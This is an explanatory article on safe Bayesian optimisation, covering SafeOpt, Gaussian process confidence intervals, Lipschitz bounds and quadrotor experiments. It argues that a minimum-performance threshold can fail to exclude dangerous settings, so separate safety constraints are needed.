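# Keeping safety constraints separate from the performance objective in optimisation

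## What is constrained optimisation under unknown safety limits?

Constrained optimisation is the search for the setting that scores best among those that meet certain conditions. An example is designing the cheapest bridge that keeps its safety margins. In the textbook version, the engineer has formulas for both the score and the conditions, so a computer can check any candidate without risk. When the safety limits are unknown, the engineer has no such formulas and can learn how good a setting is, and whether it is safe, only by trying it on a real machine. The trial may wreck the machine or hurt someone.

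Researchers have defined "safe" in two ways. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) counts a setting as safe if its performance stays above a minimum. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) defines safety by separate measurements, with their own limits. Both papers use the same statistical tools and search method.

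### Tuning a system by experiment

Most machines that move have a controller, a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A controller has a few adjustable numbers, usually fewer than ten. A choice of values for all of them is called a setting, written a. The objective f(a) is a single number that measures how well the machine performs with that setting, such as how closely a drone follows its path or how fast a robot walks.

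*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) surveys 110 studies in which researchers tuned real hardware by experiment. An engineer can use this method without knowing the equations of motion, or even the control law, as long as she can set some of the controller's parameters and measure the result. But each test takes time and wears the machine, so engineers can often run only a few tens of tests. The measurements are also noisy. Testing the same setting twice gives slightly different scores because sensor readings contain errors and the machine never starts from exactly the same position.

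Performance alone is rarely enough. If the objective is to use little energy, the best controller is one that does nothing, so the engineer has to add a condition on how far the machine may stray from its path. A safety constraint is a condition of the form g(a) ≥ 0, where g is a second quantity that each test measures. For a drone near a wall, g(a) could be the smallest distance to the wall during the flight. If the rule is half a metre of clearance, the engineer subtracts 0.5 and keeps the same form. With q such limits, Berkenkamp and colleagues write the problem as:

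maximise f(a) subject to g_i(a) ≥ 0 for all i = 1, …, q.

For example, let a be how aggressively a controller acts, from 0 to 10, and let its performance be f(a) = 10a − a². The system is safe only if a ≤ 3, so the safety constraint is g(a) = 3 − a ≥ 0. Performance is highest at a = 5, where f = 25, but that setting is unsafe because g(5) = −2. The best safe setting is a = 3, where f = 21. This is easy to work out from the two formulas, but the optimiser has only noisy values of f and g at the settings it has already tried.

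### When the limit has to hold

How hard the problem is depends on what the engineer knows about the limit and on when it applies.

Sometimes the engineer knows the limit in advance. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, 2014) gives the example of a chemist who knows that certain mixtures of reagents explode. The chemist writes this down as a rule, and the optimiser excludes those mixtures before it starts. In the running example, an engineer who knew that the limit was a ≤ 3 would search only from 0 to 3.

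In other problems the limit is also unknown, but only the final answer has to respect it. Gelbart and colleagues' main example is a food company that wants a low-calorie version of a popular cookie and requires that at least 95% of tasters like it. Each taste test gives only an estimate of that share, so the company can never be certain that a recipe passes. It instead requires that the recipe pass with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of error it accepts. Testing a bad recipe only wastes a taste test, so the algorithm can try recipes that may fail. It multiplies the expected improvement from a recipe by the probability that the recipe passes, so a very promising recipe can be worth testing even if it is unlikely to pass.

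The strict case is the one in which every single test has to respect a limit that nobody knows beforehand. Stenger and colleagues' example is a chemical reactor whose temperature must never pass a critical value. Sui and colleagues worked with a medical one, electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after injury, where a badly chosen pattern can cause the patient pain. A good final answer does not make up for harm done in the seventh test. Researchers reserve the name *safe* optimisation for this case, and it is the one in which the definition of safety matters most, because the optimiser must judge each setting before it has any measurement of it. (There is some middle ground: a few methods allow a fixed budget of failures.)

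### Gaussian processes and confidence intervals

To judge an untried setting, the optimiser needs a prediction and an estimate of how wrong it might be. Both usually come from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that models an unknown function by assuming that similar settings give similar results. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) illustrate this in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* with temperature sensors spread through a building. A reading in one spot is a good guide to the temperature a metre away but a poor one to the temperature at the far end of the floor. Likewise, the model's uncertainty is small near a tested setting, while far from every test its prediction and uncertainty return to the values assumed before testing.

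The engineer expresses "similar" through a kernel, a function k(a, a′) that gives the covariance between the values at two settings, that is, how strongly they vary together. After n noisy tests with results y, the predicted mean μ and standard deviation s at any setting a are:

μ(a) = **k**(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**y**

s²(a) = k(a, a) − **k**(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**k**ᵀ

Here **k** lists the covariances between a and the tested settings, **K** holds the covariances among the tested settings, **I** is the identity matrix and σ² is the noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of past results, with more weight on results from similar settings. The standard deviation starts at the value the engineer assumed and shrinks as tests accumulate near a.

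From these two numbers the optimiser builds a confidence interval, the range that should contain the true value with a stated probability:

mean ± β^(1/2) × standard deviation.

A larger β is more cautious because it widens the interval, which reduces the chance that the true value lies outside it. In the strict case, the optimiser may treat a as safe if the lower end of the interval for g(a) is at or above zero.

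Take the running example with one test, at a = 1, and ignore noise, so that the result is exactly g(1) = 2. Suppose the engineer assumed beforehand that g is about 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 2, and that the correlation between two settings a distance d apart is exp(−d²/8). With β^(1/2) = 2 the model gives:

| Setting a | True g(a) | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Confidence interval |
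|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.94 | 0.49 | 0.95 to 2.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | 0.94 | −0.12 to 3.65 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.21 | 1.59 | −1.97 to 4.39 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.27 | 1.98 | −3.69 to 4.23 |

All four intervals contain the true value, but every mean is too optimistic. An optimiser that used the means would classify a = 5 as safe. One that uses only the lower ends of the intervals certifies settings up to about 1.94 and needs more data to go further. It therefore leaves out a = 2, which is in fact safe.

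Choosing β needs care because a search relies on many predictions over many tests, and a single value outside its predicted interval can cause an accident. An interval of two standard deviations covers about 95% of cases for only one prediction at one setting. For a function drawn from a known Gaussian process over a finite list of settings, Srinivas and colleagues use β_t = 2 log(|D|t²π²/6δ), where |D| is the number of settings, t is the number of the test and δ is the total probability of failure. With 101 settings and δ = 0.05, the multiplier β^(1/2) is about 4.0 at the first test and about 5.5 at the thirtieth, which makes the intervals wide and the search slow. In practice most engineers fix the multiplier at 2 or 3. Stenger and colleagues warn that this often voids the theoretical guarantee, even when the search remains usefully cautious.

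### Exploration and exploitation

Bayesian optimisation uses the predictions of a model like this one to choose the next setting, tests that setting and updates the model with the result. At each step, the optimiser can either exploit, by testing where the model predicts a high score, or explore, by testing where its predictions are uncertain.

Srinivas and colleagues point out that always testing the most uncertain setting wastes effort, because it maps the whole function, including regions that could never contain the maximum. It also makes no use of the scores collected, since the standard deviation in the formula above depends only on which settings were tested, not on the results. Always testing the setting with the highest predicted mean tends to settle on the first decent peak found. They instead combine the two by testing the setting with the highest value of mean + β^(1/2) × standard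 deviation, the upper end of the confidence interval for f. Suppose one setting has a predicted score of 20 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has 17 with a standard deviation of 3. If β^(1/2) is 2, the upper ends are 22 and 23, so the optimiser tests the second setting.

This rule does not take safety into account. In the running example, it would move towards a = 5, where performance peaks, and test unsafe settings on the way. When Sui and colleagues ran it alongside their own algorithm, it did not stay safe.

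In ordinary optimisation, an engineer explores to find settings that score well, but when the safety limits are unknown, she must also explore to learn which settings she is allowed to test. A test near the edge of the known safe region can help her learn this, so it can be worth running even if nobody expects a good score from it.

### The Lipschitz constant

Some algorithms add a second assumption, a bound on how fast a function can change. The Lipschitz constant L is a number such that, for any two settings a and a′,

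|g(a) − g(a′)| ≤ L × |a − a′|.

In the running example, g falls by 1 for each unit increase in a, so L = 1 for the safety constraint. The slope of f goes from 10 down to −10 over the range, so L = 10 for f.

With the bound, one measurement can show that nearby settings are safe. If g(a) is known, then g at a distance d away is at least g(a) − L × d, and the setting there is safe if that value is zero or more. With g(1) = 2 and L = 1, every setting within 2 units of a = 1 is safe, right up to the limit at a = 3. When tests are noisy, the optimiser uses the lower end of the confidence interval instead of g(a). If that lower end is 1.5 at a = 1, the optimiser can certify settings only up to a = 2.5.

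This method depends on having the right L. An engineer who cautiously guesses L = 2 can certify only up to a = 2 from the same exact measurement, and needs further tests to approach 3. One who guesses L = 0.5 certifies everything up to a = 5, and the next test may break the machine. Since engineers seldom know L for a real system, Berkenkamp and colleagues left it out of their drone experiments and certified settings using only the Gaussian process intervals. That still assumes a bound of sorts, because the kernel encodes how quickly the function is likely to vary.

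### Why the search needs a safe place to start

These methods extend safety from settings already known to be safe, so they need at least one such setting to start from. Before any test, the Gaussian process in the running example predicts g = 0 with a standard deviation of 2 everywhere. The confidence interval therefore runs from −4 to 4 at every setting, and no setting qualifies as safe. A Lipschitz constant doesn't help either, because it bounds the change from a known value, and no value is known yet. Sui and colleagues write that without any knowledge of the function, "we do not even know where to start our exploration".

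Every algorithm in this family therefore takes as input an initial safe set, which is one or more settings that the engineer knows to be safe before the search begins. She may get these settings from a simulation or from experience with similar machines, and they don't have to perform well. In the running example, a = 1 is enough, even though it gives f = 9 and a value of 21 is safely available. Newer methods still have this requirement. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) replaces the usual way of computing the uncertainty but still assumes a non-empty initial safe set.

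The starting point also limits where the search can end. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on tuning mobile phone networks, notes that a badly chosen initial set and very cautious confidence settings can leave the algorithm stuck near where it began. Even a well-run search may miss the best safe setting. Suppose the controller in the example were also safe between a = 6 and a = 7, where f reaches 24. A search that starts at a = 1 and moves only by certified Lipschitz steps could never reach that range, because the settings in between are truly unsafe. Such an algorithm can guarantee only the reachable optimum, which is the best setting that certified steps can reach from the initial safe set.

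## How does an optimiser work when safety means a minimum level of performance?

The simplest definition of safety requires measuring only the objective, f. The engineer picks a minimum performance level h, and a setting a counts as safe if f(a) ≥ h. Sui and colleagues built their 2015 algorithm, SafeOpt, on this definition. SafeOpt searches for the setting with the highest f(a), and every setting it tests must be safe.

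The engineer learns both how well the machine performed and whether the test was safe from the single noisy number each test returns. The optimiser therefore needs only one Gaussian process, one Lipschitz constant and one threshold. The engineer also supplies a finite list of candidate settings and an initial safe set.

### One round of the search

After each test, the optimiser updates the Gaussian process and recomputes the confidence interval for f at every setting. It then keeps only the part of the new interval that overlaps the earlier ones. If the interval at some setting was 5 to 9 and the new one is 4.5 to 8, the optimiser keeps 5 to 8. The lower end can therefore only rise and the upper end can only fall, so a setting that has entered the safe set never leaves it. However, if an interval misses the true value once, the error stays for the rest of the run.

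Next, the optimiser works out which further settings it may test. It uses the Lipschitz bound as before, but with h in place of zero. If ℓ(a) is the lower end of the interval at a safe setting a, the optimiser certifies every setting within a distance of

(ℓ(a) − h) / L.

Suppose the lower end is 6, the threshold is 4 and L = 2. The objective can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it cannot drop from 6 to 4 in less than one unit. The optimiser therefore certifies every setting within a distance of (6 − 4)/2 = 1 from a. If the lower end were 5, it could certify only the settings within half a unit, and if the lower end were 4, it could certify no new settings.

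Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) point out in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* that an engineer cannot set the threshold h equal to the performance of her starting controller, because the safe set could then never grow. She has to set h somewhat lower and accept that some of the controllers she tests may perform worse than the one she already has.

The optimiser then looks for the safe settings that are still worth testing, which are potential maximisers and expanders. A potential maximiser could still be the best setting, because the upper end of its interval is at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set. An expander is a setting whose test might certify further settings as safe. To find the expanders, the optimiser takes each safe setting in turn, assumes its true value equals the upper end of its interval, and checks whether that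 value would certify anything outside the safe set.

Finally, the optimiser takes all the potential maximisers and expanders together and tests the one with the widest interval.

This example of one round uses invented numbers, again with h = 4 and L = 2. The candidate settings are half a unit apart. The engineer started from a = 1.5 and a = 2 and has tested both several times.

| Setting a | Confidence interval | Width | Potential maximiser? | Expander? |
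|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 to 5.6 | 2.0 | no | yes |
| 1.5 | 5.0 to 5.8 | 0.8 | no | no |
| 2 | 6.0 to 6.8 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| 2.5 | 5.9 to 7.9 | 2.0 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 4.6 to 8.8 | 4.2 | yes | yes |

The interval at a = 2 has a lower end of 6, which is high enough to certify every setting from 1 to 3 as safe, so the safe set now consists of these five settings. It includes a = 1, even though the interval there reaches down to 3.6, because the Lipschitz bound from a = 2 guarantees at least 4.

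Settings below a = 2 cannot be the best, because their upper ends are under 6. But a = 1 is still an expander. If its true value were 5.6, the objective half a unit away would be at least 4.6, and the optimiser could certify a = 0.5 as safe. The same check fails for a = 1.5, a full unit from a = 0.5, because 5.8 − 2 = 3.8. The optimiser does not need to test a = 1.5 again.

The optimiser tests a = 3 because that setting has the widest interval. Suppose the result narrows the interval to between 7 and 7.8. The optimiser can now certify as safe settings up to 3 + (7 − 4)/2 = 4.5. It also stops considering a = 2 as a potential maximiser, because the upper bound there, 6.8, is less than the lower bound of 7 at a = 3.

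Expanders matter because an optimiser may have to test poor settings to reach a better one. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule, Safe-UCB, which always tests the safe setting whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck on a local peak because it passed over low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set, just above the threshold, even when a higher peak lay beyond them. SafeOpt tests such settings, whatever their score, because they might extend the safe set.

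The safe set tends to grow in bursts. The optimiser may run several tests that only narrow the intervals at the edge of the set before one more result lets it certify a group of new settings. The search stops when every potential maximiser and expander has an interval no wider than ε, an accuracy the engineer chooses. The optimiser then recommends the safe setting whose interval has the highest lower end.

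### The reachable optimum

When tests have no noise, testing the initial safe set certifies some neighbouring settings, testing those certifies more, and the search ends when no test adds anything. The settings collected by then form the reachable set, and the best of them is the reachable optimum. No method that relies on the same Lipschitz bound can certify any more settings.

The running example shows the process at work. Take f(a) = 10a − a² with L = 10, start from a = 1, and let the candidate settings be 0.1 apart. Leave aside the separate limit a ≤ 3 for now and require only that f(a) ≥ 5. If the engineer always tests the highest setting certified so far, the search runs as follows, with distances rounded down:

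| Test | Setting a | f(a) | Margin above 5 | Distance certified | Safe set reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 9.00 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 12.04 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 16.59 | 11.59 | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 21.76 | 16.76 | 1.67 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 24.96 | 19.96 | 1.99 | 6.7 |

After five tests, the safe set includes the peak at a = 5. The steps get longer as the search climbs, because a higher score leaves more room above the threshold. Past the peak the steps shrink again, and the search ends at a = 9.4, the last candidate where f is at least 5.

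When measurements are noisy, the optimiser learns f only to within some accuracy ε. Sui and colleagues therefore subtract ε before each step, so a setting a′ is reachable from a if f(a) − ε − L × d ≥ h, where d is the distance between them. In the example, ε = 1 removes one candidate from each end of the reachable set. With ε = 4, the search could never leave a = 1, because 9 − 4 − 5 = 0, which is below h.

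A gap of unsafe settings is harder to get past. Let h = 4 and L = 2, and suppose the objective falls steadily from 8 at a = 2 to 3 at a = 5, then rises steadily to 12 at a = 9.5. The settings between 4.4 and 5.5 are unsafe. A search that starts at a = 2 certifies settings up to a = 4, then approaches 4.4 in ever shorter steps. It never crosses the gap to reach the peak of 12, so it recommends a = 2, which scores 8.

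The optimiser can't cross the gap by taking a longer step. When it certifies a setting at distance d, the same calculation certifies every closer setting. A step across the gap would therefore certify the unsafe settings inside it, which can't happen if L is correct and the confidence intervals hold. With two or more parameters, the search can go round an unsafe region if there is a safe route with enough margin along it.

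Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, trace the problem to SafeOpt's assumptions that safety depends only on the setting and that nobody can intervene once a test has begun. On a robot, however, a monitor can follow the machine's movements and switch to a backup controller before anything breaks. Their algorithm first learns which states a backup controller can recover from, then tries settings outside the safe set under that protection. Given certain assumptions about the robot's dynamics, it converges to the best safe setting overall, even if that setting lies on the far side of a gap. However, it only works on systems that can be rescued in the middle of a test.

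Even a dip that stays above the threshold can slow a search. If the threshold in the last example were 2.9, the whole range would be safe, but the margin at a = 5 would be only 0.1. If each test has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the engineer uses intervals of two standard deviations, she needs about 100 tests at that setting alone before the lower end of the interval reaches the threshold. Tests at neighbouring settings would reduce that number somewhat. *Safe global optimization of expensive noisy black-box functions in the δ-Lipschitz framework* (2019) describes a similar case for a search over one parameter. The algorithm got past a dip close to the threshold and found the part of the safe region with the global optimum, but only after a huge number of evaluations around the dip.

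### The guarantee

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test in the run satisfies f(a) ≥ h and, after a finite number of tests, the recommended setting scores within ε of the reachable optimum. The engineer chooses both δ and ε.

The proof assumes that L really is a Lipschitz constant for f, that the engineer knows a bound on how complex f is, that the noise is bounded, and that the initial safe set is truly safe. The number of tests t is sufficient once

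t / (β_t γ_t) ≥ C (|R| + 1) / ε².

Here |R| is the number of settings in the reachable set, γ_t measures how much t tests can reveal about the function, β_t sets the width of the confidence intervals, and C depends only on the noise. Doubling the required accuracy quadruples the right-hand side, but the number of tests must more than quadruple because β_t and γ_t also grow with t.

The argument behind the formula is that repeated testing narrows the widest interval among the expanders as long as the safe set stays the same. Once all these intervals are narrower than ε, either the next test certifies a new setting or the optimiser has already certified everything reachable to that accuracy. The list of settings is finite, so the safe set must eventually stop growing. The same narrowing among the potential maximisers then identifies a setting close enough to the best.

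Sui and colleagues also describe a variant that certifies a setting if the lower end of its own interval is at or above h, even when the Lipschitz bound from its neighbours is too weak to certify it. The safe set can then grow faster, and the choice of L matters less. The safety guarantee still holds, but the bound on the number of tests is worse because the size of the full list of settings replaces |R| + 1. Some popular versions drop the Lipschitz bound. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue against this in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, because an engineer who knows such a bound has extra information that the algorithm should use.

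### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues compared three methods: SafeOpt, Safe-UCB, and the unrestricted rule of Srinivas and colleagues, which ignores the threshold.

The first experiments used 100 random artificial functions that matched the model's assumptions exactly, each defined on a grid of 50 by 50 settings. Each function had 100 random safe starting points, and each run allowed 100 tests. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely tested a setting below the threshold, while the unrestricted rule did so repeatedly. On average, SafeOpt also came closer to the reachable optimum than Safe-UCB. The unrestricted rule found settings better than the reachable optimum because the threshold did not restrict it.

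The film experiment used the MovieLens data, collected in 1997 and 1998, which contains 100,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, that 943 users gave to 1,682 films. Each "setting" was a film, and the objective was a particular user's rating of it. Sui and colleagues used one group of users to describe each film by 20 numbers, so that films with similar numbers tend to please the same people. They then recommended films to other users. The safety threshold was the mean of all ratings, so a recommendation was unsafe if the user rated the film below that mean.

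The algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated, and they received that rating after each recommendation. Each run was set to last 300 rounds, but in one version it ended at the first unsafe recommendation. The unrestricted rule made one much sooner than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB. In the other version, the run continued after unsafe recommendations. The unrestricted rule then covered almost the whole reachable set, but the films it recommended had a lower average rating. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely made an unsafe recommendation, and SafeOpt reached slightly more films than Safe-UCB.

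For one user, all three methods started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt's first four recommendations, including *Stargate* and *Star Wars*, all scored above the threshold. The unrestricted rule moved away from similar films more quickly, and its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below the threshold.

This experiment is a better test of safety than of optimisation. Ratings take only five values, so every method soon found a film with the top score. The average user had also rated only about 106 films, so 300 rounds gave each method plenty of time to search.

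The medical data came from rats with spinal cord injuries. Researchers had stimulated the animals' spinal cords through implanted electrodes and recorded the electrical activity of their lower-limb muscles. Each setting was four numbers giving the positions of the positive and negative electrodes, and the objective was the muscle response, which therapists want to be strong. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 different electrode configurations. The results resembled those for films. Over 300 rounds, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set, while the unrestricted rule soon chose a configuration below the threshold.

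These results support the claim that SafeOpt can explore without falling below a threshold, but the conditions were favourable. Both applications used existing data, so no user or animal was at risk from a wrong choice. In the medical case, Sui and colleagues also fitted the kernel to the experimental stimulations, which gave the algorithm more information about how the response varies than a therapist would have about a new patient. They also do not report exactly how they set the width of the confidence intervals. Fiedler and colleagues infer from the description that they used a rule of thumb. If so, the formal guarantee did not cover the experiments.

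### Why a minimum level was a natural choice

In film recommendation, the worst a recommendation can do is displease the user. The user's rating, which is the objective, already measures this, so a separate safety measurement would add nothing.

The link between performance and safety is weaker for the spinal cord. Sui and colleagues require a muscle response above a threshold because, they reason, bad configurations set back rehabilitation and are often painful. But muscle activity does not measure pain, so the threshold protects the patient from pain only to the extent that painful configurations also produce weak responses. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) later treated a paralysed patient in 564 trials over ten weeks, using an algorithm that models safety and benefit as separate functions (*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*).

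A low score is often a sign of danger in controllers too. In their quadrotor paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues reason that an unstable controller usually performs much worse than a stable one if the test lasts long enough, so a minimum score should exclude most unstable controllers. Defining safety as a minimum score also saves work, since the engineer has only one function to measure and model. Researchers still use this definition. In *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025), several machines tune their controllers side by side, and each may test only parameters whose predicted reward stays above a threshold h.

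### Why the best setting is also the safest

Under this definition, the safety margin of a setting is f(a) − h, the amount by which its performance exceeds the minimum, h. Since h is the same for every setting, a setting that performs better than another also has a larger margin, and the setting with the highest performance has the largest margin.

The threshold removes only settings that score below h, so if any setting is safe, the best one is too. In the running example, the peak is at a = 5, where f = 25. The safe settings run from about 0.5 to 9.5 when h = 5, and from about 2.8 to 7.2 when h = 20. The best setting is a = 5 in both cases, so lowering the threshold would not raise the best safe score.

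With the separate limit a ≤ 3, by contrast, the best safe setting is a = 3, where f = 21 and the margin is zero. Relaxing the limit to a ≤ 3.5 would raise the best safe score to 22.75, so the engineer has a reason to seek a looser limit. A minimum performance level gives her no such reason, because any change that improves the objective also moves the machine further above that minimum.

The threshold h affects the search. With h = 5, an exact measurement at a = 3 shows that every setting within 1.6 units is safe, up to a = 4.6, and one more test at a = 4.6 brings the peak at a = 5 into the safe set. With h = 20, the same measurement shows only that settings within 0.1 units are safe, so the search needs many more tests to reach the peak. A higher threshold can also leave a gap of unsafe settings that the search cannot cross to reach the best setting. The optimiser may still have to test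 poor settings close to the threshold to get past them, so exploration can conflict with both performance and safety, even though those two never conflict with each other.

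## When does a minimum performance level fail to keep a system safe?

SafeOpt guarantees, with high probability, that every setting it tests satisfies f(a) ≥ h, where f(a) is the setting's performance and h is the minimum allowed. The engineer wants to avoid breaking the machine or hurting anyone, and the guarantee covers this only if the dangerous settings also score below h.

### When a threshold can separate safe from dangerous

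Suppose we know the score of each candidate setting in a finite list and whether it is safe. A threshold h sorts the list correctly if every safe setting scores at least h and every unsafe setting scores less. Such a threshold exists if and only if every safe setting scores higher than every unsafe one.

To prove this, suppose some h sorts the list correctly, and take any safe setting a and any unsafe setting b. Then f(a) ≥ h > f(b), so a outperforms b. For the other direction, suppose every safe setting outperforms every unsafe one, and let h be the lowest score among the safe settings. Then every safe setting scores at least h and every unsafe setting scores below h, so h sorts the list correctly.

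A minimum performance level can't separate safe settings from dangerous ones if even one dangerous setting scores higher than a harmless one. If a dangerous setting scores 20 and a harmless one scores 15, any threshold up to 15 admits both, and any higher threshold excludes the harmless one. Rescaling the objective, for example by taking its logarithm, doesn't help because the order of the scores stays the same.

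Excluding a safe setting usually sacrifices only some performance or time, while allowing a dangerous one can wreck the machine. An engineer might therefore accept losing some safe settings and set the threshold h just above the score of the best dangerous setting. If the best setting overall is safe, she can still find it, provided the search can reach it. But she doesn't know the score of the best dangerous setting. She also has to set h below the score of her starting controller, which is usually poor. The search is meant to find settings that improve on this controller, and any that do will pass the threshold, even if they are dangerous.

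### The running example

In the running example, f(a) = 10a − a², and the machine is safe only up to a = 3. The table shows which settings between 0 and 10 pass at different thresholds.

| Threshold h | Settings that pass | Safe settings among them | Dangerous settings among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 3 | above 3, up to 10 |
| 5 | 0.53 to 9.47 | 0.53 to 3 | above 3, up to 9.47 |
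| 16 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 3 | above 3, up to 8 |
| 21 | 3 to 7 | only 3 | above 3, up to 7 |
| 24 | 4 to 6 | none | 4 to 6 |

Raising the threshold makes things worse here, although an engineer worried about accidents would naturally do it. About 72% of the passing range is dangerous at h = 5, 83% at h = 16, and 100% at h = 24. The safe settings fail first because the settings between 3 and 7 outperform all of them.

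In the earlier search with h = 5, the margin above the threshold grew over the first four tests, at a = 1, 1.4, 2.1 and 3.2, while the true safety margin, g(a) = 3 − a, shrank from 2 to 1.6, 0.9 and −0.2. The fourth test had the best score so far, but it broke the safety limit.

The accident happened because the optimiser never measured g. The Lipschitz constant was right, the measurements were exact, and every setting the optimiser certified scored at least 5, so more data or wider confidence intervals would not have prevented the accident.

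The same objective would work if the danger were different. Suppose the machine fails when the controller is too timid, below a = 1, or too aggressive, above a = 9. The score is 9 at both limits and higher between them, so a threshold of h = 9 separates safe from unsafe exactly.

### Two experiments with a drone

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested both kinds of objective on a small commercial quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In each test the drone had to move one metre sideways while overhead cameras recorded its motion for five seconds. The manufacturer doesn't disclose how the on-board controller turns commands into motor speeds, so the researchers had no accurate model from which to calculate good settings.

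The first experiment used a simple controller with two gains. One sets how strongly the drone reacts when it is away from its target position, and the other damps its velocity. The objective penalised the squares of the position error, velocity, tilt, angular velocity and control input, added up over 350 moments of the flight, so a lower total meant better performance. The only safety requirement was that each test achieve at least 95% of the initial controller's performance on this objective.

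The search range deliberately included gains that were certain to crash the drone. Berkenkamp and colleagues, who first published this experiment in 2015, note that an ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with one of these, at the corner of the range where the model is most uncertain. SafeOpt made its first few tests close to the initial gains, then spread out across the safe region, and then concentrated on the best part of it. In 30 tests, performance never fell below the threshold and the drone did not crash. The drone's movement, which was poor with the initial gains, became fast and smooth.

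For the second experiment they used a more sophisticated controller, again with two parameters. The time constant τ sets how quickly the drone tries to reach its target, and the damping ratio ζ sets how strongly it resists overshooting. The controller commands an acceleration of

(position error) / τ² + 2ζ × (velocity error) / τ.

This time the objective was only the tracking error, measured as the root-mean-square distance between the drone and its target. The threshold was 75% of the initial controller's performance, and the search started from τ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.8.

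With only this threshold to restrict it, the optimiser classified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe. Reducing the time constant from 0.9 to 0.3 multiplies the commanded acceleration for a given position error by nine. It amplifies errors in the position measurement by the same factor, so the drone reacts violently to noise. Berkenkamp and colleagues stopped the run before exploration was complete, after a serious crash. They had chosen cautious settings for the Gaussian process, which later proved conservative for the real drone, so overconfidence about the tracking error is an unlikely explanation. The objective measured only how quickly the drone reached its target, which a short time constant improves.

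They then added a separate safety constraint. A drone that oscillates around its target turns back and forth quickly, so they required the largest angular velocity during the flight to be at most 0.5 radians per second, about 29 degrees per second. As a formula, the constraint is g(a) = 0.5 − (largest angular velocity) ≥ 0. The limit was tight because the drone can hardly make the movement at less than 0.4 radians per second, so the margin was usually under 0.1, about the size of the measurement noise they assumed.

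With this limit in place, the optimiser stopped expanding before it broke the constraints. It tried higher damping ratios instead of moving to ever shorter time constants. More damping kept the rotation moderate, which made slightly shorter time constants safe and improved the tracking. The best setting combined high damping with a short time constant, at the edge of the safe set.

The two runs of the second experiment are a fair comparison because they used the same drone, controller, task and objective, but they provide only one example of a crash, on one drone. Angular velocity is only a sign of danger, and Berkenkamp and colleagues chose it because they knew how quadrotors fail. A drone can fly into a wall while hardly rotating, and preventing that would take another constraint.

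### Would a better cost function have been enough?

Someone could object that the crash only shows that tracking error was a bad objective. The first experiment is the best evidence for this view. Its cost included tilt, angular velocity and control input, which all grow when a controller becomes unstable, so dangerous settings tended to score badly and a performance threshold was enough to keep the system safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues also attribute the difference to the cost function, writing that tracking error doesn't capture safety in the way that a weighted sum of states and inputs does.

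The objection is right that a suitable cost function can work, but the first experiment's success can't be credited to the cost function alone. That experiment was also easier because it used a simpler controller, whose performance was expected to be roughly quadratic in the gains, and a stricter threshold, 95% instead of 75%.

A summed cost can also favour a flight that is briefly dangerous over one that stays within the limit, which here is an angular velocity of 0.5 radians per second. If the cost adds up the squares of 350 measurements, a flight that stays at 0.3 radians per second throughout scores 350 × 0.09 = 31.5. A flight that is perfectly steady except for five measurements at 2 radians per second scores 5 × 4 = 20, which is better on this term even though the flight reaches four times the limit. The engineer could put the largest value into the cost instead of the sum, but a good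 result elsewhere, such as very accurate tracking, could still offset a dangerous spike.

Changing the cost function also changes which setting is best. A weight on angular velocity penalises all rotation, including rotation well within the limit. If the engineer makes the weight large enough to push every dangerous setting below the threshold, the drone may end up slower than it needs to be. A penalty that applies only beyond the limit avoids this, but she has to decide how large to make it. With a separate constraint, the objective stays the same and the drone can turn at any speed up to 0.5 radians per second.

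To know whether a new cost function is good enough, the engineer has to know that every dangerous setting she might reach scores below the minimum performance level h. That requires knowing which settings are dangerous, and if she knew that, she could exclude them directly. The new cost function doesn't reduce the measurements she needs either. To include angular velocity in the cost, she has to record it in every test, and those recordings are enough to impose a limit on it directly. She does need one fewer Gaussian process, because she models one function instead of two.

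### When low performance is the harm

Sometimes the minimum performance level is exactly what people want, as in the film experiment of Sui and colleagues. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives another example, a fictional company called Zonlex that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. A bad version harms the company only through lost revenue.

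They treat this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. One option is the default, the current website, with an average reward μ₀. The learner has to make sure that after every round t,

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

For Zonlex, α is 0.1. This requirement is looser than SafeOpt's because it applies to the running total, so a single round may go badly if the learner has built up enough surplus beforehand.

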